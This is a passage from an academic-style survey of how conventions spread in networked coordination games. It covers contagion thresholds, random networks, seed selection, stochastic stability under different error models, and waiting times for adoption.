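All these values assume a finite seed in an infinite population. If instead each player starts on A with some small probability, a result of Lee and Valentinyi suggests that A spreads on the four-neighbour grid for any q below 1/2. Some two-by-two blocks then start on A by chance, and they survive because each member has two of four neighbours on A. When the edge of a larger block reaches one of them, the player in the corner between the two has a neighbour in each and switches. The next player along the edge then switches too, and so on until the whole row is on A. In the chain of regions, the threshold stays at 1/(m + 1), because any two adjacent regions that start entirely on B can stay on B. So the low value for the grid probably understates how easily A would spread there in practice, whereas the low value for tightly knit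 regions is more reliable.

### Finite networks

Easley and Kleinberg show that if the seed stays on A in a finite network, A reaches everyone unless the players outside the seed include a group with cohesion above 1 − q. Consider the first member of such a group who might switch. More than a share 1 − q of this person's neighbours are in the group and still on B, so less than a share q can be on A, and the person stays on B. Conversely, if the spread stops early, the remaining B-players form such a group, since each has less than a share q of their neighbours on A.

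In the previous section's example of two groups of four friends, with α = 0.5 and so q = 0.4, the second group's cohesion keeps A out when the first group is the seed. Suppose a marketer can persuade one more person. If the marketer picks one of the three people in the second group who are not on the joining link, the person on the link has two adopters among four contacts and switches, and the last two follow. If the marketer instead picks the person on the link, who seems the natural choice, each of the other three sees only one adopter among three friends and stays on B. Easley and Kleinberg give a larger example in which, again, only some choices restart the spread.

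Bridges between groups are therefore better at passing on news than at passing on conventions. The person at the far end of a bridge hears about A early but sees only one adopter. Easley and Kleinberg suggest this is one reason political movements often build support locally, since joining is risky and people want to see many others join first. They cite Doug McAdam's finding that strong ties mattered more than weak ones in recruiting students for the Freedom Summer campaign of the 1960s.

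Checking every possible blocking group is impractical because the number of groups grows exponentially with the population. Higgins and Sabarwal (2023) avoid this in *Control and spread of contagion in networks with global effects* by simulating the spread. Their algorithm lets A spread from a seed of initial adopters until it stops, lowers q just enough for another player to switch, and repeats until everybody has adopted. The last q is the largest at which that seed converts the whole network, and finding it takes no more checks than there are players outside the seed. In simulations with 1,000 players, adding links made it harder for a seed of a given size to spread A, because each adopter was then a smaller share of other players' contacts.

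### Random networks

Morris's methods require knowledge of the whole network. In *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010), Lelarge fixes only how many players have each number of neighbours and links them at random. The resulting condition for a large cascade agrees with one that Duncan Watts derived less rigorously in 2002.

In a large random network, two neighbours of the same player rarely know each other, so at first most players see only one adopter. A player with r neighbours then switches if r is below 1/q. Let pᵣ be the share of players with r neighbours and λ the average number of neighbours. A randomly chosen link leads to a player with r neighbours with probability r × pᵣ/λ, and if that player switches, A can continue along the other r − 1 links. The cascade keeps growing if each new adopter converts more than one other on average, which means that

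the sum of r(r − 1)pᵣ over all r below 1/q is greater than λ.

The largest q that allows this is the contagion threshold of the random network. When q is below the threshold, a single well-placed adopter can convert a positive share of the population, though not always everyone. When q is above it, a randomly chosen adopter converts a negligible share.

This threshold is never above 1/3 in a network where a positive share of the players are connected to one another. If q were higher, one adopter could convert only people with one or two neighbours, who form chains that never branch. If everyone has r neighbours, with r at least 3, the threshold is 1/r. With eight neighbours it is 1/8, compared with 3/8 on the grid with eight neighbours, so A would have to be seven times as good as B to spread, rather than 1.67 times. The threshold is higher on the grid because of local clustering, which lets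 new adopters who share neighbours convert them together.

More links can help or hinder a cascade. Suppose every pair of players is equally likely to be linked and q = 0.15, so that one adopter is enough to convert anyone with up to six neighbours. Lelarge's condition then allows large cascades only if the average number of neighbours is between just over 1 and about 7.5. Near the lower limit, the network has so few links that a player with many neighbours soon blocks the spread of A, and there is no other route. Near the upper limit, there are too many such players.

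Cascades near the upper limit are rare but very large. Most initial adopters convert hardly anyone, but one in the right place sets off a cascade through nearly the whole connected network. Such a network may withstand many small shocks and then cascade after another that is no bigger. Beyond the limit, a randomly chosen seed must make up a positive share of the population to start a large cascade. Below a critical seed size, players with many neighbours stop each small cascade separately, but above it the cascades merge and convert these players too.

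### Players with different thresholds

If people value A and B differently, each has their own adoption threshold. Easley and Kleinberg's result for finite networks still holds if a blocking group is defined as one where the fraction of each member's neighbours inside the group exceeds one minus that member's threshold. The effect of a single person with a high threshold depends on the network. On a line, someone with a threshold above one half adopts A only after both neighbours have, so A cannot spread past them. On a four-neighbour grid where everyone else has a threshold of at most 1/4, A spreads around the high-threshold player, who adopts it once all four neighbours have.

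*Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) allows any thresholds. Some players may use A whatever others do, and they replace an outside seed. The paper rescales each player's links so that everyone needs the same total weight of adopting neighbours. The equilibrium with the most adopters is found by starting with everybody on A and repeatedly switching players who lack enough support to B, until nobody else switches. Best responses that start with everybody on B lead to the equilibrium with the fewest adopters. The gap between the two equilibria shows how many people stay with B only because others do.

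When thresholds vary, an action can also spread from a very small group of players where a uniform threshold would stop it. In the lecture slides *Economics of Networks*, Sadler considers players who meet new neighbours at random each period and whose costs of adopting A are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one example, if a share x of the population uses A in one period, a share (√x)/2 uses it in the next. Adoption that starts at 1 per cent rises to 5, 11, 17 and 20 per cent over the next four periods and levels off at 25 per cent.

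### Using both actions at a cost

Many people can use both actions if they accept a deduction from their payoff. Goyal and Janssen (1997) study this option in *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination* when A is payoff-dominant but B is risk-dominant, so q is above one half. Without the option, A could not spread from a finite seed on any network.

In their example, 100 researchers in a row, each with two contacts on each side, choose between two electronic networks, A and B. Two contacts who are both on A earn 10 each, and two who are both on B earn 8 each. If one is on A and the other on B, the one on A earns 4 and the one on B earns 7. These payoffs make q equal to 4/7. A researcher can also subscribe to both networks at an extra cost s, using A with anybody who has A and B with everybody else. Researchers 1 to 10 start on A and the other 90 on B.

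If s is above 2, nobody buys both. Researcher 10 has half their contacts on A, which is less than 4/7, and switches to B. Then researcher 9 is in the same position, and A eventually dies out. If s is below 0.5, researchers on both sides of the border buy both subscriptions. Their neighbours can now reach them through A, so those nearest the A side no longer need B and drop it. By the third period, researchers 1 to 12 use only A and 13 to 16 use both, and the border keeps moving until B disappears. With s = 1, researchers 10 and 11 keep both subscriptions and the border does not move.

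For a continuous population around a circle, Goyal and Janssen prove that A displaces B if

s < (a − b)(b − c)/(2(d − c)),

and that B displaces A if s is higher, provided each action starts with a large enough stretch of the circle. Beyond that, the starting shares do not matter. They matter much more if everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. In the example, A then wins from a 10 per cent share only if s is below about 0.3, but it wins from a 90 per cent share at any cost.

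Oyama and Takahashi (2010), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option*, work out what can happen on any network. In one of their examples, matching pays 11 on A and 10 on B, while a mismatch pays 0 to the A-player and 3 to the B-player. Suppose the players stand in a line with one neighbour on each side, and that payoffs and the cost s of using both actions are averages per contact. Someone with one neighbour on A and one on B earns 6.5 from B and 10.5 − s from using both. The next person has one neighbour who uses both and one on B, and earns 10 from B or 10.5 − s from using both. If s is below 0.5, both people add A. The first person can then match both neighbours on A, and so drops B and earns 11.

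Other networks allow A to spread at higher values of s. In this example, A can spread from a finite seed on some network if s is below 40/19 (about 2.1), and B can do so on some network if s is above 5/3. Between those values, the network determines which action can take over. With only two actions, contagion on any network implies contagion on the simple line, so networks can be ranked by a single number. No such ranking exists once players can use both actions. When s is between 5/3 and 40/19, A can spread only on more complicated networks, such as one that Oyama and Takahashi construct from players with different kinds of neighbourhood.

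### Choosing the seed

A marketer with k free samples wants to give them to the people who will bring in the most other users. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) prove that finding the best k people is NP-hard, and analyse a greedy method instead. It first picks the person who would bring in the most adopters alone, then the person who would add the most adopters to that total, and so on.

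The method has a guarantee if each player's threshold is random and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If all neighbours count equally, a player's chance of adopting is then the share of neighbours who have adopted. The final result is the same, on average, if each player instead picks one neighbour at random to copy and adopts A when the chain of picks leads back to the seed. Once the picks are made, each member of the seed reaches a fixed set of players, and the seed reaches everyone in at least one of these sets. An extra member therefore never adds more to a large seed than to a smaller one contained in it, because the large seed may already reach some of the same players. This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity.

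Each greedy choice therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible result. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap is left, which is always below 37 per cent. So the greedy seed achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible expected spread, minus a small error from estimating the spread. In tests on large networks of scientific collaboration, greedy seeds also did better than seeds made up of the people with the most links or the most central positions. Mossel and Roch later extended the guarantee to any rule under which each player's chance of adopting shows diminishing returns.

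With known, fixed thresholds, the returns can increase instead. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a circle, each with two contacts on either side, and q = 0.4. One adopter converts nobody, because each contact has only one adopter among their four contacts. Two adjacent adopters convert the whole circle. Now add some isolated pairs of friends, and give the marketer two samples. A sample given to one member of a pair yields two adopters, because the friend follows, while a first sample in the circle yields only one. The greedy method therefore gives one sample to each of two pairs and ends up with 4 adopters instead of 1,000.

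A better method would not solve the problem in general. Kempe and colleagues show that with fixed thresholds and n players, it is NP-hard to guarantee a result within a factor of n¹⁻ᵋ of the best for any ε > 0. For small ε, such a guarantee is barely better than none, since a single adopter who converts nobody is already within a factor of n.

The 63 per cent guarantee thus depends on thresholds being spread evenly from 0 to 1, an assumption that fits coordination games poorly. If everyone faces similar payoffs, their thresholds will be close to the same q. A marketer should then compare groups of neighbours as possible seeds, because the value of persuading one person may depend on also persuading the person next to them.

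## How random error selects one convention in the long run

When players never make mistakes, the outcome depends on where the population starts. A small chance of error removes this dependence in the long run. If any player may occasionally choose the wrong action, no pattern of behaviour is permanent, because some sequence of errors leads from any pattern to any other. The population keeps moving between conventions, but it may spend far more time in one than in another.

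The argument uses Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present state and chance. Without errors, a convention lasts forever once the population reaches it, so the chain may end in either one. With errors, the chain has exactly one long-run distribution, which gives the share of time the population spends in each state, whatever the starting point. A state is stochastically stable if it keeps positive probability in the limit as the error rate goes to zero. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) used this method to choose between equilibria that the classical refinements could not separate.

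The errors may be slips, deliberate experiments, or the choices of newcomers who don't know the local history, but they have to continue. Blume points out that the population's behaviour never settles permanently. However rare the errors are, the population will at some point return to a state where nearly everyone uses the other action, though such episodes take up a smaller share of the time as errors become rarer.

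### Two models of error

In the simpler model, players who revise make a mistake with constant probability ε, however much the mistake lowers their payoff, and otherwise choose a best response. Mailath and colleagues, Young and Ellison all used versions of this model, which differ in who meets whom. In the version by Mailath and colleagues, everyone meets everyone, while Ellison's players meet only their neighbours on a circle. Young's players come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and respond to an incomplete sample of recent play.

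Blume's model uses the logit rule, which makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. If u(A) and u(B) are the player's total payoffs from the two actions, given what the neighbours are doing, the player chooses A with probability

e^(βu(A)) / (e^(βu(A)) + e^(βu(B))).

The parameter β is the precision of choice. At β = 0 the player chooses between the two actions with equal probability, and as β grows the rule approaches a best response.

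Suppose a player has two neighbours in a pure coordination game where each match on A gives a payoff of 2 and each match on B gives 1. If both neighbours use A, choosing B lowers the player's total payoff by 4, and with β = 1 the player does so 1.8 per cent of the time. If both use B, choosing A lowers it by only 2, and the player does so 11.9 per cent of the time. Under a constant mistake rate, the two errors would be equally likely.

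### The long-run distribution under the logit rule

If players on any finite network revise one at a time, in random order, using the logit rule, the long-run probability of each state is exactly proportional to e^(βΦ), where Φ is the potential function.

When two states differ only in whether one player chooses A or B, the player's neighbours act the same way in both, so the denominator of the logit formula is the same. The probability of moving from the state with B to the state with A, divided by the probability of moving back, is therefore e^(β(u(A) − u(B))). The difference u(A) − u(B) is the player's gain from switching to A, which equals the rise in Φ. If the probability of every state is proportional to e^(βΦ), the state with A is then e^(β(u(A) − u(B))) times as likely as the state with B, so moves in the two directions are equally frequent. This holds for every pair of states that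 differ in one player's action, so the distribution does not change over time. Since the chain has only one long-run distribution, this must be it.

The smallest interesting case is a ring of four players with the payoffs of 2 and 1 from the last example. There are four links, so Φ is 4 × 2 = 8 when everyone uses A and 4 × 1 = 4 when everyone uses B. These are the probabilities of all sixteen states at β = 1:

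| Pattern | Number of states | Φ | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 1 | 8 | 88.6% |
| Three on A | 4 | 4 | 6.5% |
| Two adjacent players on A | 4 | 3 | 2.4% |
| Two opposite players on A | 2 | 0 | 0.1% |
| One on A | 4 | 2 | 0.9% |
| All on B | 1 | 4 | 1.6% |

The odds of finding everyone on A rather than everyone on B are e^(8β)/e^(4β) = e^(4β). They are even at β = 0, about 55 to 1 at β = 1 and about 3,000 to 1 at β = 2. As β grows without limit, the probability of the all-A state approaches 1, so it is the only stochastically stable state.

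The distribution gives the share of time the population spends in each state, but not how long each visit lasts. In the ring of four, the all-B state is exactly as likely as any one state with a single B-player, because Φ is 4 in both. But a single B-player usually switches at the first chance to revise, while an all-B population tends to stay that way for a while. Visits to the all-B state therefore last longer but happen less often.

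On a network with m links, the odds of all-A against all-B are e^(βm((a−d)−(b−c))). These odds depend on the number of links but not on their arrangement, and they favour the risk-dominant action on every network. The arrangement strongly affects how long the population takes to adopt that action, as the next section explains.

In a large population, though, complete agreement is rare at any realistic β. With 1,000 players on the ring and β = 1, somebody is nearly always making a mistake. About 96 per cent of the players use A at any time, so in practice the prediction is that nearly everyone will follow the risk-dominant convention.

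This is also the distribution of the Ising model of a magnet. With A as +1 and B as −1, Montanari and Saberi define the energy of a state as

H = −(sum of xᵢxⱼ over all links) − (sum of hᵢxᵢ over all players),

where xᵢ is player i's action and hᵢ is (1 − 2q) times the number of i's neighbours. The long-run probability of a state is then proportional to e^(−βH), with β measured in suitable units. The translation is exact, because Φ equals a constant minus H × ((a − d) + (b − c))/4. The energy is lower when neighbours agree. The terms hᵢ act like an external magnetic field that pulls everyone towards A, and they are positive when A is risk-dominant. If q is one half there is no field, and the two conventions are equally likely at every β. Precision corresponds to the inverse of temperature, so a population that chooses carelessly is like a hot magnet.

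### Counting mistakes

With a constant mistake rate there is usually no such formula, so theorists count errors instead. In the ring of four, where q is 1/3, if everyone uses B and one player switches to A by mistake, each neighbour now has half their own neighbours on A. If the neighbours revise before the mistaken player does, they switch to A and the last player follows. If everyone uses A, one mistake changes nobody else's choice, because each neighbour still has half their own neighbours on A. Two opposite players must err together before the other two have a reason to switch. Leaving B takes one error and leaving A takes two, so when errors are rare the population spends nearly all its time on A.

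Ellison (2000) turned this kind of count into a general test in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*. A convention's basin of attraction is the set of states from which best responses are certain to lead to it. Its radius is the smallest number of errors that can take the population out of the basin. Its coradius is the smallest number of errors that is enough to bring the population into the basin from any state outside it. If the radius is greater than the coradius, the convention is the only stochastically stable state.

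The test works because each additional error needed to move between conventions multiplies the probability of the move by ε. A population leaves a convention of radius R about once in ε⁻ᴿ periods, and returns to a convention of coradius C within about ε⁻ᶜ periods at most. In the ring of four, A has radius 2 and coradius 1. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a stay in A lasts on the order of 10,000 periods and a return to it takes on the order of 100.

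Suppose 101 people all play the earlier game with one another, each earning 3 per link if everyone uses A and 4 if everyone uses B. Since q is 2/5, it takes 40 errors to move the population from B to A and 60 to move it from A to B. A is therefore stochastically stable, although everyone would be better off with B. The payoff when everyone agrees affects these counts only through q. A convention with a high payoff may still be fragile if its members lose little by abandoning it once a minority has left.

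If the same 101 people stand in a circle and interact only with the two nearest on each side, the result is the same, but the numbers of errors needed are very different. Two adjacent errors are enough to start A spreading round the circle. Leaving A takes at least 34 errors, because they must break up every run of three adjacent A-players. Any such run can keep playing A indefinitely, since each member has at least two of their four neighbours on A. In general, with k neighbours on each side and N players, the coradius of A is at most k and its radius is at least N/(k + 1). Weidenholzer gives N > (k + 1)² as a sufficient condition for A to be the only stochastically stable state.

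On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, a risk-dominant action A with q above 1/4 cannot spread from a few players by best responses alone, but occasional errors can help it spread. Suppose two diagonally adjacent players switch to A by mistake. The two players who complete the square each have two neighbours on A, so they also switch, and the block of four can then survive. Later, a single error beside the block leads the next player along that side to switch. Montanari and Saberi note that physicists call this process nucleation. A small block may disappear, but one above a certain size tends to grow.

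The total number of errors along this route is large, but they need not happen together, because the population can stay at each intermediate state until the next error occurs. Ellison's modified coradius allows for this by subtracting the radius of each intermediate state from the total. For A on the grid, the modified coradius is at most 2. If the grid's opposite edges join up so that nobody is on a border, the radius of A is at least the length of the shorter side. Leaving A on a ten-by-ten grid therefore takes at least ten errors.

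The two models of error do not always agree in two-action games. Suppose one person has n contacts who have no other contacts. With a constant mistake rate, a single error by the person in the middle can convert everyone, in either direction, if enough of the contacts respond before that person revises again. Both conventions are therefore stochastically stable. Under the logit rule only A is, because the person in the middle loses n(a − d) by being the only one to leave A, but only n(b − c) by being the only one to leave B. Logit errors select the risk-dominant convention on every network, while constant mistakes are sure to do so only if the network meets some condition, which rings, grids and uniform matching all satisfy.

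### Three or more actions

Risk dominance compares two actions, and ½-dominance, its natural extension to games with more actions, is more demanding. An action is ½-dominant if it is the only best response whenever at least half of a player's neighbours use it. If a game has such an action, constant mistakes select it in a large enough population under uniform matching and on the ring, and also on the grid. But many games have no ½-dominant action. *The Evolution of Conventions* had already noted that stochastic stability and risk dominance are "essentially the same" with two actions but differ in general.

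Young's example has three actions, here called X, Y and Z. The entries are the payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | Neighbour plays X | Neighbour plays Y | Neighbour plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays X** | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| **Player plays Y** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **Player plays Z** | 0 | 0 | 6 |

X risk-dominates both Y and Z in pairwise comparisons, and it also has the highest payoff. But X is not ½-dominant, because the best response to neighbours split equally between X and Z is Y, which earns 5 on average while X earns 4.

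With uniform matching and 101 players, Y is the long-run convention. The population can leave X after as few as 38 errors, if those players all choose Z by mistake. Everyone's best response then becomes Y, not Z. Leaving Y takes about 40 errors. On a ring where each player has two neighbours, X is the long-run convention instead. A player with one neighbour on X and one on Y prefers X, so a single mistaken switch from Y to X can convert the whole ring. A mistaken Z in an all-X population may push the two players beside it to Y, but the ring soon returns to X.

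So with three actions, the network can determine which convention random errors select. Weidenholzer reports further work with Carlos Alós-Ferrer on a ring where each player has two neighbours. On this ring, errors always select an action that is risk-dominant in every pairwise comparison if there are three actions, but not always if there are more. In some games, the stochastically stable states are mixtures in which different conventions coexist.

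### When error rates depend on the state

A constant mistake rate implies that people err as often in a convention that suits them as in one that doesn't. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that this is hard to defend if errors represent experiments. In their example, two players earn 8 each if both use B and 6 each if both use A. If one uses A and the other B, the A-player earns 4 and the B-player earns nothing. A is risk-dominant, with q = 2/5. But when everyone uses B, they all earn the highest payoff in the game, so it is unclear why anyone would experiment.

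Suppose that players err with probability ε in states from which best responses lead to A, and with the smaller probability εˣ, where x is above 1, in states from which they lead to B. Leaving A still takes errors by about 60 per cent of the population, and leaving B takes errors by about 40 per cent. But the probability of each error out of B now has an exponent x times as large, so in a large population B becomes the stable convention once 0.4x exceeds 0.6, or x exceeds 3/2. With 101 players, x = 2 and ε = 0.01, the 60 errors needed to leave A have a joint probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰, and the 40 needed to leave B about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

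Bergin and Lipman prove a much more general result. With a suitable choice of small error rates that vary by state, the process with errors can come as close as one likes to any long-run distribution that the error-free process allows, such as one that puts all the probability on a single convention. The prediction therefore comes from an assumption about how error rates vary between states, specifically how fast they fall to zero. If errors are only twice as common in one convention as in the other, the number of errors needed to leave each convention still decides the outcome, and A remains stable.

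They concluded that economists needed a concrete theory of why people err. The logit rule is one such theory. Its error rates depend on the state, since a mistake is less likely the more it lowers a person's payoff. It still selects the risk-dominant convention in two-action games, so the result does not require constant error rates. But logit errors depend only on the difference between the payoffs of the two actions. If people try another action because they are dissatisfied with how much they earn, the logit result does not rule out the reversal. A later section describes experiments on how people's errors actually vary.

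Local interaction provides a stronger defence. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi prove in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* that in local interaction games, for any given structure of errors, the risk-dominant convention is the only one selected once the population is large enough. The circle of 101 people shows why. The two errors needed to reach A count as four when x = 2, and as only 20 even when x = 10, but leaving A still takes at least 34. As the circle grows, leaving A takes more errors, while reaching it still takes two.

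The two theorems are compatible because Bergin and Lipman fix the population size and then choose the error rates, whereas Lee and colleagues fix the error rates and let the population grow. In practice, the defence is convincing if A can spread through the population after a few errors, as it can on a circle. On a random network, where the contagion threshold is never above 1/3, an action with q = 2/5 cannot spread from a small group. The number of errors needed to reach A may then grow with the population, and the way people err probably matters about as much as it does under uniform matching.

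### Adding an action that nobody wants

Kim and Wong raise another objection, about actions that are worse than the others whatever the neighbours do, which one would expect to be irrelevant. Bergin and Lipman's game can be extended with a third action, C, which always earns −3W, where W is a large positive number. Against a C-player, B earns −W and A earns −2W.

Suppose all 101 players use A and one of them chooses C by mistake. Each of the others now meets 99 A-players and one C-player. Staying on A earns 99 × 6 − 2W, while switching to B earns −W, because B earns nothing against A. If W is above 594, everyone else switches to B, and the player on C soon does too. One error is enough to move the population out of A, but leaving B takes more than one, so B is now the stable convention. This is true even though players choose C only by mistake.

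The size of the penalty makes this example rather artificial. One person's error has to do enough damage to make 100 others change their behaviour, and the necessary damage grows with the population. When players have few neighbours, a much smaller penalty can change their best response. On a ring with one neighbour on each side, W only has to be above 6, but the error then affects only the people close to it.

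Weidenholzer (2010), in *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions*, works out the consequence for a ring with k neighbours on each side. At worst, one player who chooses C by mistake makes all 2k neighbours abandon A. A spreads back from any surviving run of k + 1 A-players. Leaving A therefore takes at least one error for every 3k + 1 players, and A remains the only stable convention if the ring has more than (k + 1)(3k + 1) players. With two neighbours on each side, the ring needs more than 21 players, compared with more than 9 in the original game. The published version, Weidenholzer (2012), extends the result to grids whose opposite edges join up. The result fails on a ring where each player's neighbourhood covers much of the population, because a suitable extra action can then make any equilibrium of the original game stable.

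### Learners who care about risk

All these models assume that players compare average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, drop this assumption for players who meet a random member of the population. A learner values an uncertain payoff R at

(1/θ) × log(average of e^(θR)),

where θ is the learner's attitude to risk. A positive θ gives extra weight to good outcomes and a negative θ to bad ones. At θ = 0 the formula reduces to the average payoff.

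Attitudes to risk change the adoption threshold and therefore which convention errors select. Suppose one convention is payoff-dominant while the other uses the maximin action, the one with the higher worst possible payoff. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in a large population, the payoff-dominant convention is stochastically stable when θ is above a single cut-off, and the maximin convention is stochastically stable when θ is below it. This holds under both constant mistakes and the logit rule, although the cut-offs may differ.

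In the earlier game that pays 3 for matching on A and 4 for matching on B, an A-player who meets a B-player earns 2 and the B-player earns nothing. A is then both the risk-dominant and the maximin action. With constant mistakes, the threshold reaches one half when θ is about 0.28. A learner with this θ values an even chance of 4 or nothing at about 2.5, rather than 2, so a mild taste for risk is enough to make B the stable convention. With logit errors, the cut-off is about 0.42. For learners between these two values, constant mistakes select B and logit errors select A, even though both models select A when players are neutral towards risk.

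If the same action is both payoff-dominant and maximin, errors always select it, whatever the players' attitudes to risk. This includes the pure coordination game, where both actions have the same worst payoff. Errors therefore select the better messaging service regardless of how users feel about risk. For games with more than two actions, Mohammadi and colleagues prove similar results under constant mistakes, provided one equilibrium is payoff-dominant or maximin in a suitably strong sense.

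In their model, players face risk because they do not know whom they will meet. A player who interacts with every neighbour and sees what each is doing faces no such risk, so the result does not apply directly to a local interaction game. It would matter on a network if each player met one randomly chosen neighbour at a time. The threshold would then depend on θ in the same way. Risk-seeking players could end up with the better convention on a large enough ring with constant mistakes.

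## How long a better action takes to spread

Random errors eventually lead a population to the risk-dominant convention, but this may take anywhere from a few weeks to longer than the age of the universe. Montanari and Saberi note that Ellison was the first to stress that a long-run prediction matters only if it comes true in a reasonable time.

Suppose the 101 people from the previous section all start on B, the adoption threshold is 2/5, and a player who revises makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time. If everybody plays everybody, leaving B takes 40 simultaneous errors. The chance of this at any given moment is about 10⁻⁵², so the wait is on the order of 10⁵² periods, where a period is the time in which each player revises once on average. If a period lasted one second, the universe would be about 4 × 10¹⁷ periods old. On the circle with two neighbours on each side, two errors close together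 are enough. This can happen in about a hundred places, each with a chance of about 1 in 10,000, so the wait is something like a hundred periods. Adding more people makes the wait far longer when everybody plays everybody but hardly affects it on the circle.

Ellison's two cases differ in how many neighbours people have and in how the links are arranged. Later work shows that the arrangement matters more.

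### Small groups as footholds

Young extended the argument from circles to any network in which small groups can adopt A on their own. He calls a group autonomous if, when errors are rare, it spends nearly all its time on A even when everyone outside it stays on B for ever. Under the logit rule, this happens exactly when the potential Φ is higher with the whole group on A than with any other pattern inside the group. This can be checked by computing a ratio for each subset of the group. The ratio is the number of links that join the subset's members to one another or to the rest of the group, divided by the sum of its members' numbers of neighbours. The group is autonomous if this ratio is above q for every subset, including the whole group. Young calls a group close-knit if the ratio is high enough for every subset.

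Being close-knit is a stricter condition than being cohesive. A cohesive group can keep A once it has adopted it, and a close-knit group also tends to adopt A on its own.

On a ring where each player has two neighbours, a run of s players has s − 1 links inside it, and its players' neighbour counts add up to 2s, so the ratio of internal links to total neighbour count is (s − 1)/(2s). With α = 1 and q = 1/3, a run needs four players to be autonomous. With α = 0.25, meaning the innovation is 25 per cent better, it needs ten. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, the ratio for a square block of side m is 1/2 − 1/(2m), so a three-by-three block is autonomous if α is above 1, while α = 0.25 requires a ten-by-ten block.

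Young proves that if everyone belongs to an autonomous group of no more than some fixed size, the waiting time has an upper limit that does not depend on the population size. Each group reaches A in a time that depends on its own size, all the groups can do so at once, and any outsiders who switch to A only help. The grid meets this condition for every positive α because a large square has few links across its border relative to the number inside. No two neighbours of a player on the grid are linked to each other, so the result does not require a player's friends to be friends with each other.

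Young measures the time until a given share of players, say 99 per cent, use A and are very likely to keep using it. The second condition is necessary because noisy players may adopt A in large numbers and then drop it. The precision of choice β has to be in a middle range, because players never stay coordinated if it is too low, and it takes a very long time for anyone to try A if it is too high.

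A can spread quickly. In Young's simulations with α = 1 and β = 1, it reached 99 per cent of players in fewer than 25 periods, both on a grid and on a circle where everyone had four neighbours. A player whose four neighbours all use B would take about 54 periods on average to try A. Nearly everyone adopts A in less than half that time because most players switch after a neighbour has done so.

A few players may also lie outside any small close-knit group. Young compares two networks in which everyone has four neighbours except for one hub with very many. In one, the players form a branching tree whose end points all connect to the hub. In the other, everyone but the hub belongs to a fully linked group of four. With α = 2/3 and β = 1, the time for 99 per cent of players to adopt A has no upper limit on the tree as the population grows. In the network of small groups, it stays below 25 periods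 because enough groups adopt A on their own for the hub to adopt it too.

Small improvements spread much more slowly than large ones. On the grid with β = 1, the wait is many thousands of periods for the smallest values of α and under 20 periods once α is above 1. Young then imagines a series of innovations, each starting when the last has spread. For average payoffs to grow by 1 per cent per period, each innovation has to be at least 40 per cent better than the one before. For 3 per cent growth, it has to be at least 80 per cent better. He concludes that social institutions tend to change in large jumps. The exact figures depend on the grid and on β, but small improvements spread more slowly for a general reason, which is that they need a larger group to hold on to them.

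### The barrier on the easiest path

Young's condition guarantees fast spread but does not identify the networks where spread is slow. Montanari and Saberi covered both cases by measuring how far the potential has to fall before it can rise to its maximum at the all-A convention. In the earlier example of two groups of four friends, Φ had to fall from 15 to 13 before the second group could finish switching. Under the logit rule, the time to get past a fall of size D is on the order of e^(βD). There are usually many routes to all-A, and when errors are rare the population almost always takes the one whose largest fall is smallest.

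Montanari and Saberi write this in the notation of the Ising model, where hᵢ is (1 − 2q) times the number of player i's neighbours. Number the players in the order in which they switch to A. After the first t have switched, the height of the path is

(number of links between the first t players and the rest) − (sum of hᵢ over the first t players).

The barrier for a given order is the greatest height along the way, and Γ is the lowest barrier that any order can achieve. If the population could start from some mixed pattern with a higher barrier than all-B, Γ refers to that pattern instead. The typical hitting time of all-A from the worst starting point is then

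exp(2βΓ + o(β)),

where o(β) stands for terms that become negligible compared with β as β grows. Part of the proof is to show that some easiest path never requires anyone to switch back to B, which is why it is enough to compare orders of adoption.

On a ring with two neighbours each, h = 2α/(2 + α). The best order is to switch one player after another along the ring. The adopters then always have two links to the rest, so the height after t switches is 2 − th. It is greatest after the first switch, which gives

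Γ = 2 − h = 4/(2 + α).

With α = 1 this is 4/3 for a ring of any size. The barrier is a fall of 2 in Φ, because the first adopter gives up two matches on B worth 1 each. The hard part is therefore getting one person to try A. The formula leaves out the time A then takes to spread round the ring, because that time does not grow exponentially with β.

The number of neighbours alone does not determine the barrier. Compare a square grid with a random network in which everyone also has four neighbours, and let α = 1.5. On the grid, adopters can form a compact block with many links inside it. In a large random network, the surroundings of almost every player look like a tree, so s connected adopters have only s − 1 links among them. The change in Φ from all-B, when the adopters form the best available shape, is:

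| Number of adopters | Square grid | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | −5 | −5 |
| 4 | −2 | −5.5 |
| 6 | +0.5 | −6.5 |
| 9 | +6 | −8 |

On the grid, Φ has passed its lowest point once the fourth adopter completes a square. But on the random network, each further adopter lowers Φ by another 0.5 until adopters make up a fixed share of the population. The barrier therefore grows in proportion to the population, and the waiting time grows exponentially.

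Montanari and Saberi prove the following results for networks with n players. In the small-world networks, each player on a d-dimensional grid also has k long links, and the probability of a long link between two players is inversely proportional to the distance between them raised to the power r.

| Network | Growth of Γ |
|---|---|
| Links only within a fixed distance, any α above 0 | Bounded |
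| Small world with mostly short extra links (r ≥ d) | At least log n/log log n |
| Small world with many long links (r < d) | Proportional to n |
| Random network, k neighbours each, α below k − 2 | Proportional to n |

The two small-world results also require α to be small enough. When r is at least d, A spreads much as it does on a grid, but small, highly connected pockets delay the last stages.

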